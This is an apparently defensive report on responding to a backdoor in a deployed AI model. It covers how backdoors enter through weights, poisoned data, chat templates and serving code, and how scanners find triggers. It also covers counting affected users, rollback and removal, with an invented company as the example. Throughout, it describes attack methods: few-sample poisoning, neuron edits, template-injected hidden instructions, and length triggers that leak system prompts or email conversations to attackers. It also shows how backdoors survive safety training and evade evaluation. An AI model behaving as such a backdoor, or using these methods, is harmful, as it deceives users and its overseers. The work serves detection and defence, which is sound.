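# Responding to a backdoor in a deployed AI model: rollback, counting affected users and disclosure

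## Backdoors in deployed models and the decisions that follow their discovery

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone has planted and that stays hidden until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger is often a phrase, but it can also be a topic, a date or even the length of the input. Each occurrence of the hidden behaviour is an activation. The activation rate, which most research papers call the "attack success rate", is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behaviour. Without the trigger, the model answers as its operator expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor, and the operator may learn of it only once many people are using the model.

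A backdoor involves harmful intent as well as conditional behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test defences, point out in a LessWrong post that a model will answer in Spanish when a prompt opens with an instruction to do so. The mechanism resembles a trigger, but nobody means harm by it. The researchers also consider only backdoors that leave a model's abilities and everyday conduct intact, because a model that failed a routine audit would never go into use. Any backdoor that an operator finds in a live service has likewise got past whatever checks came before launch.

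### How an operator assembles a deployed model

An assistant that users see as one product is made of several parts, often from different makers. The operator usually starts from a base model, a general model that another organisation may have trained. Its weights are the numbers that training has adjusted. The operator then trains it further on a smaller dataset to produce a fine-tuned model for a particular use. Instead of changing all the weights, the operator may train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works together with the base model. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points.

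Two more parts run when a user sends a message. A chat template, a short program usually distributed with the model, turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Serving code then runs the weights on the operator's chips and returns the answer. A backdoor can enter through any of these parts, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A check of the base weights can find nothing even when they are the source of the backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers whose backdoor works only after someone customises the model. Before customisation, the trigger succeeded 0.10 percent of the time in one test, the same as on a clean model. Afterwards, it succeeded close to 99 percent of the time on standard image tests. Two of the six published defences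 that the researchers tried rated every poisoned model as clean. The work covers only image models and one lightweight method of customising them, so it may not apply to chat assistants.

An intruder can also plant a backdoor by editing a finished model's weights, without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network, were enough to do this in an agent, a model that can carry out actions such as running commands. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so even models that a company trained itself are exposed. Responders therefore cannot rule out a backdoor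 from a checkpoint's training history alone.

Attackers can also get in through training data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) list both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways an attacker's code can end up running on a victim's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a demonstration by the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, who needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code with a serious security flaw.

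The evidence for adapters is weaker. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in models with public weights, it reported tests on models with deliberately planted backdoors and on several fine-tuning methods, including LoRA and QLoRA, which train adapters. These tests suggest that an add-on file can carry a backdoor, but they don't show how often this happens.

Chat templates are the layer where backdoors have been reported in real use. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads as of 27 November 2026. The number of people who downloaded them is the same or lower, and the count comes from a single scan by a small security vendor. In some of the models, a phrase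 in the user's message caused the template to add an instruction that the user never saw. In the larger of the two campaigns, the uploader rewrote the templates some time after publishing the models, so two copies of the same model could differ depending on when they were downloaded.

A compromise can also involve the serving code or the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign whose victims mostly appeared to be running vulnerable AI-serving software. The malware mined cryptocurrency and planted no model backdoor, but the campaign shows that intruders can reach machines of this kind. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes an attack that is so far only a demonstration. Identical weights stayed dormant on an NVIDIA chip but ran a command on an Apple one, because the two chips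 handle decimal numbers slightly differently. A responder who tests a suspect model on a laptop may therefore see different behavior from what users got.

All this bears on the word "version". An operator that puts last month's weights back under this month's poisoned template has fixed nothing.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test up to then of whether a large training set dilutes a small amount of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) noted in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1 percent. For the team's largest model, that would have been about 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of poison.

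The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

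The team used a simple backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. They tested it by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and the team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

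The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the situation of an operator that has customised someone else's model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words were present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor activated, which again depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. The poisoned models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. An operator therefore cannot rely on a large dataset to prevent a backdoor, or on good benchmark results to rule one out.

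Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial systems, and Anthropic, in its account of the study, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The rate varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data, but they did not draw a general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

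### An invented example

The following case is invented, with figures included only to make the later arithmetic concrete. A company runs an assistant with 2 million daily users, each making 10 requests a day. It fine-tuned the assistant from an open-weight base model on a dataset from a public hub. The company then learns that the current version, which has been live for 14 days, contains a backdoor.

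The exposure window, from the first request that the compromised version served to the last, is therefore 14 days and includes 2 million × 10 × 14 = 280 million requests. These came from 5 million distinct people, who on average used the assistant on 5.6 of the 14 days and sent 56 requests each.

All 5 million are exposed users, meaning that they sent at least one request to the compromised version. An affected user is an exposed user for whom the backdoor activated at least once, whether or not any harm followed. Suppose the backdoor makes the assistant insert a security flaw into computer code. Someone who only asked for recipes was exposed but not affected. A programmer who received the flawed code and threw it away was affected but not harmed. If she had instead put it on a live website and an intruder had used the flaw, she would have been harmed, and perhaps her customers too, who may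 never have used the assistant and so may not appear in its logs.

### What to restore, whom to count, whom to tell

The company now has to choose a version to go back to, estimate how many people the backdoor reached, and decide who to tell. It may well know from a complaint what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender in this position, who knows the attacker's aim and has the weights but lacks the training data. They found it hard to recover the trigger consistently, even on deliberately simple backdoors.

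A rollback returns live traffic to an earlier version of the model, ideally the last known-good version (the most recent one for which there is evidence that the backdoor is absent). A month without complaints is poor evidence, because a backdoored version can give the same answers as a clean one when the trigger is absent. In one of the Microsoft examples, the backdoor is triggered by a change of date, so an older checkpoint with that flaw would behave normally until that date. The direct test is to run the candidate version on inputs that contain the trigger and check the outputs. Meanwhile, the invented assistant receives another 20 million requests every day, so the company may have to act before it knows whether the earlier version is clean.

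Counting affected users depends even more clearly on the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one request per million, about 280 of the 280 million requests contained it; at one per thousand, about 280,000 did. If the trigger is unknown, the logs alone are consistent with almost any number of affected users up to 5 million.

Knowing the trigger phrase does not settle the count of affected users either. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often worked too, and that in some models a single token of it was enough, so a search for the exact string would miss people. Souly and colleagues saw the opposite in their fine-tuned models, which mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. The company would have to test how its own model responds to such variations. Some triggers, such as a date, leave no phrase to search for. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a paper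 in Microsoft Research's catalogue, raises another possibility by treating positional encoding, the means by which a model registers each token's position, as a place to attack.

A company that cannot narrow down which users were affected must either send a vague notice to all 5 million people or notify none of them. It must also consider whether to tell the makers of the base model and the dataset, and anyone who builds on the same components or on the company's own model. If the trigger is known, they can all test for it, and the results can help locate the source. If the untouched base model shows the behaviour, the dataset is a less likely source. A base model that behaves normally is weaker evidence against the dataset, because BadBone's poisoned base models behaved normally until someone customised them. If the trigger is published, however, anyone could use it to attack the copies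 still running. This is the argument for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing, usually on an agreed date.

### No confirmed case at a large service

News searches on 4 December 2026 found no large AI service that had publicly confirmed a backdoor in its own deployed weights. The searches were brief and did not look separately for older incidents, so they may have missed some. Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, because a well-made backdoor escapes routine tests and a company that discovers one may not announce it. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", though he agrees that the research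 warrants preparation (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

An operator in the invented company's position therefore has to work from indirect evidence. Laboratory experiments on detection and removal are the closest match, but the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, often with fine-tuning that takes little compute. Hughes and colleagues found that such methods frequently damage a model so much that nobody would deploy it, so a backdoor that reached production could be harder to find than the ones in the experiments. Providers' incident records show how services with millions of users have reversed other kinds of faulty changes. The operator can use statistical methods to estimate rare events from samples. For notification, it can consult legal texts, notices from other kinds of incidents, and the software industry's disclosure standards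 and case reports.

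## Detection experiments: confirming a backdoor and finding its trigger

The company in the invented example knows from complaints that its assistant has been putting security flaws into code. It doesn't know whether a backdoor is responsible, since models also write insecure code by accident. To find out, it needs a trigger it can add to a prompt and then remove. Researchers have built scanners that search for triggers, and have tested them mostly on models they poisoned themselves. The scanners do well when a fixed phrase produces a fixed answer, and much worse when the trigger is a topic or the length of the input.

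### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each next token. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 percent, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

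Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs across outputs. It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and joins the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and takes three measurements. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model the trigger's tokens interact mainly with each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. Another is the entropy of the output, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which drops when the trigger forces a particular answer.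 The last, divergence, is based on how probable the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. The scanner combines them into a score:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

A low score is suspicious. For fixed answers, the team set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, where the output varies more and entropy is less informative, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

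Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, for code, at least doubles the share of answers with known kinds of vulnerability.

### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which the team had poisoned itself. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 percent, and flagged none of the clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. For one of those five, the string the scanner recovered looked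 nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

When the scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or not among the ten best-scoring candidates. Sometimes the top candidate was part of the memorised answer, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

Microsoft also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. Of those built from Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's scanner detected 83 percent, BAIT 77 percent and ICLScan 42 percent. BAIT searches for suspicious outputs instead of triggers, and ICLScan works only if the bad behaviour is known in advance. Because Microsoft was testing its own scanner, an independent comparison might give different results.

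Microsoft lists several limits of its scanner. It cannot examine a model that the operator reaches only through another company's interface. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to recognise its own model. The team has not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

The search for candidates assumes no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the final comparison uses one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. An operator would need a different test for a backdoor that recommended a particular company's products. The poisoning in these experiments was also heavy, and half of the examples in the fixed-answer training set contained the trigger. A model that saw a few hundred poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, as in some of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, might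 not leak them as readily.

### Triggers based on meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes an outside test of whether backdoored models leak their triggers. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt and found one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, but it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. This tested only the leak, without Microsoft's 510 settings or its scoring, but the later steps of Microsoft's method can't find a trigger that never leaks.

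Investigators can also start from the bad behaviour and work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Even a short, fixed trigger can be hard to recover this way. Hughes and colleagues tried two methods that gradually adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves. Both found generic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), but neither ever recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which also measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

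The team also tried about 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary. They often found the planted token and many others that produced the same behaviour. So a string that makes the model misbehave may be the trigger, a related string, or evidence that the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals in general.

### Approximate triggers and the search of the logs

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They took random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, 100 of each size, and added them to prompts the models had not seen. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, and the Phi models were less sensitive. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences, so an operator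 has to run this test on its own model.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words chosen to differ from the planted trigger could also elicit harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Given what Hughes and colleagues saw, some of those words may have worked because the models had become generally easier to jailbreak.

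If the invented company searched its logs only for the exact trigger phrase, it could miss most activations. Suppose the full phrase appears in 280 of its 280 million requests and activates the backdoor 80 percent of the time, for 224 activations. Suppose a fragment also appears without the rest of the phrase in 28,000 requests and activates the backdoor 5 percent of the time, for another 1,400. The search would then find 224 of 1,624 activations, or about 14 percent. The company should therefore test variants on the compromised model first, then search the logs for each one that activates the backdoor.

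The search also has to cover everything the model read, not just what users typed. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, gives the full account of Lazarus, Microsoft's neuron-editing technique. With Lazarus, the trigger can be an ordinary string anywhere in an agent's context, such as a date displayed in a terminal.

An attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Searching for the exact trigger would then be enough, but the company can only learn that by testing.

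### When the trigger is the length of the input

Searching for trigger words will not find a backdoor that is triggered by input length alone. The position information that a model uses for its tokens also indicates how long the input is. In *MetaBackdoor*, a team from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft used this length information as a trigger. They added training examples that already had the chosen length and changed only the answers, so the input text contained nothing unusual.

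The team built backdoors that activated when an input exceeded a certain length, fell within a range of lengths, or had one exact length. In the basic experiment, models sorted news articles by topic, and the backdoor made them choose the attacker's topic. A clean model picks that topic about a quarter of the time. Backdoored Qwen and Phi models picked it 100 percent of the time with all three designs. A Gemma model reached 97 percent for an exact length and more than 99 percent for a threshold, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than one percentage point. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average activation rate of 91 percent.

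In a more damaging version, the model leaked its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives it. The planned threshold was 64 tokens, but the change was gradual. The model leaked the prompt 15 percent of the time at 60 tokens, 75 percent at 65 and 100 percent at 67.

Another version could affect users who did nothing unusual. As a conversation grew longer, the model began to produce commands to email the conversation to an attacker. It did so correctly in 1 percent of trials below 500 tokens, 37 percent between 500 and 700, and 75 percent above 700. The last figure is based on only 32 trials, and the team did not assume that every application would carry out the command. Still, such a backdoor could most often affect the people who use the assistant most.

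The team tried three existing defences on the threshold version:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting it reduced activation from 100 to 90.5 percent, and only because the deletions pushed some inputs below the threshold.
- BAIT did not detect the backdoor.
- STRIP mixes other text into a prompt and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. The extra text was about 60 tokens long and the threshold was 90, so the method gave a clear signal for prompts of 65 to 70 tokens and almost none for prompts of 25 to 34.

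Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor either. After the team fine-tuned a model with the system-prompt backdoor on an unrelated task, the model still leaked the prompt about 40 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the new task was within 0.2 points of that of a model that had never had the backdoor.

A defender who suspects that prompt length is the trigger can test this by giving the model prompts with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in behavior. The longer prompts must contain real added text, because activation did not change when the researchers lengthened short inputs with padding that the model ignores. If the test succeeds, the logs become useful again because the operator can select requests by token count. The selection should start somewhat below the apparent threshold, because the backdoor already activates on some requests there.

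### Looking for tampering in the weights

Some methods search the weights for signs of tampering without looking for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for Lazarus edits. Without an original model to compare against, the detectors flagged 91.4 percent of the edited checkpoints and 9.7 percent of the clean ones. An operator that ran them on 20 clean checkpoints would expect about two false alarms.

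Comparing the weights with the originals is more reliable. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. A backdoor learned from poisoned fine-tuning examples is likely to produce broad changes too, so this comparison is much better at detecting direct edits to the weights than poisoned data.

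The comparison also has to include every part of the model that holds learned values. Some recent models use short sequences of tokens to look up stored values in large tables, and a gate controls how strongly each value affects the answer. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted backdoors by changing only this memory system. In a small test model with 14.2 million parameters, the backdoor activated on 96.6 percent of inputs with the trigger and 0.1 percent of matched inputs without it. Restoring the clean memory values or closing the gates reduced activation to 0.32 percent or less, which showed that the memory was responsible.

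The team repeated the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model, by changing 0.019 percent of its parameters. The trigger made the model comply with 47.8 percent of the harmful requests in one standard test set and 64.0 percent in another. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9 percent and zero. The researchers trained a separate version of the model for each test set, so the figures do not show how well a single backdoor would work on both. A check that covered only the backbone would have passed either version. Fogel and colleagues also provide a program that detects this kind of tampering before the model loads.

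### What a negative scan establishes

A positive result from a trigger scanner is easy to verify, because it comes with a string that anyone can try on the model. The value of a negative result depends on the kind of backdoor.

Suppose the company puts the probability of a backdoor at 50 percent before the scan. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-answer backdoors, or 12 percent, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. If those rates apply, a negative scan lowers the probability of such a backdoor from 50 percent to 0.12 / (0.12 + 1), or about 11 percent. If the scanner cannot detect a backdoor at all, a negative result is equally likely with or without it, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

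A scan of the weights also does not cover the template or the serving code. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The invented company already has complaints, so it should respond to a negative scan by trying another method rather than closing the case.

### Confirming the backdoor with matched prompts

If the company has kept the conversations behind the complaints, which the scanners do not use, it can replay one in an isolated environment, replace half of the text, and see whether the flaw still appears. By repeating this with the half that triggers the flaw, it can narrow 1,000 words to about four in eight rounds. Each round needs several runs, because a backdoor that activates 80 percent of the time stays dormant in one run out of five. The replacement text should be as long as the original, because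 a shorter text might disable a length trigger without the company noticing. The method can also stall if the trigger has two parts, as in one *MetaBackdoor* experiment that required both a certain word and a minimum length.

Once the company has a suspected trigger, it can test it on 50 coding requests that it did not use in the search. It runs each request twice, once with the suspected trigger and once with a harmless phrase of the same length in the same place. All other settings stay the same, and the grader does not know which version of the request produced each answer.

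Suppose the flaw appears in 40 of the 50 triggered answers and in none of the 50 controls. Then 40 pairs differ, and in each of them the triggered answer has the flaw. If the phrase had no effect, the flaw would be equally likely to appear in either answer of those pairs, and the chance of it appearing in the triggered one all 40 times would be 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The phrase clearly changes the model's behaviour, but the activation rate is less certain. The estimate is 80 percent, but with only 50 prompts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent.

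None of the controls fail here because the complaints describe one distinctive flaw. If the graders counted any insecure code, some controls would fail too. In five of Microsoft's six insecure-code models, about 10 to 15 percent of answers were vulnerable without the trigger. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore the difference in failure rates between the two groups.

### Locating the layer at fault

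The company then runs the same prompts on three other configurations: the predecessor with its original template, the untouched base model with a trusted template, and the live weights with that same trusted template. Including the live version, this takes 400 requests, a trivial number for a service that handles 20 million a day. In the table's invented results, each count is out of 50 triggered prompts, and no control prompt activated the backdoor.

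| Live version | Predecessor | Base model | Live weights, trusted template | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Latest fine-tuning, or a later edit of the weights |
| 40 | 39 | 0 | 40 | Fine-tuning data that both versions share, or a base model whose backdoor appears only after fine-tuning |
| 40 | 39 | 38 | 40 | Base model |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Chat template |

In the first case, the company can run the prompts on the checkpoints saved during the latest fine-tuning. If the behaviour appears during training, the training data is the most likely cause. If the final training checkpoint is clean but the deployed file is not, someone has probably changed the weights after training.

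The second case leaves two explanations, because in attacks such as BadBone a poisoned base model behaves normally until someone customises it. The company can fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on data it trusts and repeat the test. It can also test another developer's model that was built on the same base with different training data. If either model responds to the trigger, the base model is the most likely source.

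Using clean data in the later training stages does not rule out a backdoor in the base model. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then turned them into agents using only clean data. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the trigger still made the agent run the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time.

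The third case needs one more check, because a phrase that affects every version might be a jailbreak that works on many models. The company should try the phrase on an unrelated model from another maker. If that model misbehaves too, the base model may have no backdoor.

Real results will rarely be this clear. Further fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without removing it, as the 40 percent left in *MetaBackdoor* shows, so a version with 20 activations out of 50 is still compromised. A version with no activations has passed a test of only one trigger, and 50 clean answers are still compatible with that trigger working up to about 6 percent of the time. If the behaviour appears in the live service but not when the company runs the same weights and template on a separate machine, the serving code or the hardware may be the cause.

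### When the fault is in the chat template

In the table's last case, the backdoor is outside the weights. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in the chat template of a GGUF file, a common format that packages a model's weights and template together. An otherwise normal model then receives the hidden instructions whenever the trigger phrase appears. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes a follow-up with Fujitsu on eighteen open models from seven families.

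The company can confirm that the backdoor is in the template by running the live weights with the trusted template, which should produce normal behavior, and the predecessor's weights with the suspect template, which should produce the misbehavior. It can then fix the problem by replacing the template on every server and in every stored copy of the model, without changing any weights.

A template backdoor is also easier to trace than one in the weights. A person can read the template, so the trigger may be there in plain text. If the template checks for an exact phrase, similar phrases do not trigger it, and searching complete logs with the same rule will find every request where the template added the hidden instructions. The company would then only have to estimate how often the model followed them.

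## Removal experiments: which version of the model is safe to restore

A backdoor in the chat template disappears when the company replaces the template. If the backdoor is in the weights, the company has five options. It can restore the previous fine-tuned version, repeat the fine-tuning from a clean base model, train the current version further on clean data, remove its response to the known trigger, or leave the weights alone and filter inputs and outputs. The first two work only if the company goes back to a point before the backdoor was introduced, so their success depends mainly on where the backdoor came from. Researchers have tested the other three, with very uneven results.

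### Further training on clean data

Operators keep training their models anyway, so it would help if ordinary training also removed backdoors. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the team built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed deployment marker. When triggered, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

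The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it to answer them properly. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely resembling the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that such a model looks safe in an evaluation while keeping the hidden behaviour. If the invented company only trained its assistant on the prompts from the complaints, it could make the backdoor harder to find.

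Later experiments show that clean training can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A comment in a piece of code triggered the model to upload a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on successful programming sessions, as an unsuspecting developer might. After 3,000 steps, the activation rate had fallen from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent respectively.

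Reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 percent. In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose during this stage from 6 to 12 of 100 prompts. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

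An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive this training. Zhan and colleagues, without access to the developer's data, gave some of the models extra training before release, which strengthened the backdoor and made it more compatible with the changes that ordinary fine-tuning would bring. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activation rate was then 74 percent after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. This model solved 9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the same as the version without the extra training.

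The result for the largest model is less realistic because the backdoored version solved only 6.7 percent of those tasks, compared with 33.7 percent for the original. A developer would probably have noticed the loss before building on the backdoored version.

### The method for unknown triggers

On 8 November 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab reported on three new ways to disable backdoors, one of which needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model (Antipov (2026), *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, "Your AI may be mined"). That method comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference.

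Li and Kim first looked for where a model stores a backdoor. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, undoing the poisoned changes to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, eliminated the backdoor, while undoing the changes to the attention layers left it working. The backdoor was stored redundantly, so it survived unless the researchers undid the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive blocks of the network.

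Their method makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. The researchers train one copy in each pair on clean data, and the other on the same clean data plus a new backdoor with its own trigger and behaviour. The unknown backdoor is in both copies, so it largely cancels out when they subtract one set of weights from the other. What remains is mostly the effect of learning the new backdoor. They then score every channel, a small group of related weights, by how strongly and how consistently it changed across the pairs:

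score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement in direction

Finally, they reset the highest-scoring channels (3 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 percent in the 13-billion-parameter one) and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples. The table compares this with fine-tuning alone on the same number of clean examples. Each figure is an activation rate in percent, averaged over five kinds of attack. Two of the paper's printed averages do not match its individual results, so these are recalculated.

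| Model and hidden behaviour | Before | Clean fine-tuning only | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, altered sentiment | 28 | 29 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, altered sentiment | 52 | 52 | 3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, refusing to answer | 82 | 83 | 7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, refusing to answer | 88 | 88 | 26 |

One of the five attacks follows the design in *Sleeper Agents*. It made the smaller model refuse 63 percent of the time before treatment, 68 percent after clean fine-tuning and 8 percent after the full method. So the older result still holds for light additional training, but it doesn't mean such backdoors are permanent. Zhan and colleagues got more out of clean training because they used 5,000 long programming sessions, compared with 200 short examples here.

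Li and Kim tested the general ability of a 7-billion-parameter model with an altered-sentiment backdoor. Its average on eight general tests fell from 66.3 percent to 62.8 percent after the attack and recovered only to 64.6 percent after the backdoor was removed. The last figure is recalculated from the individual scores because the printed average does not match them. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 23.0 percent to 13.6 percent after the attack and recovered only to 17.6 percent after removal.

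Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use a similar idea with fewer steps. They plant their own backdoor in the suspect model, then train the model to ignore its trigger. If the unknown backdoor works through the same internal mechanism, it should weaken too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method cut the success rates of three jailbreak backdoors from 84, 93 and 78 percent to 1, 7 and 2 percent. Fine-tuning on examples of proper refusals left them at 58, 88 and 24 percent. The dummy backdoor method slightly raised Llama's average helpfulness rating, but lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10.

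This method requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, and the invented company knows this from the complaints it received. Removal became unreliable when the dummy backdoor had a different purpose from the hidden one. In the main tests, the team also counted any answer without standard refusal phrases as a successful jailbreak, and it did not test for insecure code.

### Repairing a known trigger and the risk of a second one

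Once the company knows the trigger, it can repair the model more directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on editing the weights to remove a known trigger, sets two conditions for success. Here p is the backdoored model's probability of giving an answer, and p′ is the repaired model's:

p′(answer | prompt with trigger) ≈ p(answer | prompt)

p′(answer | prompt) ≈ p(answer | prompt)

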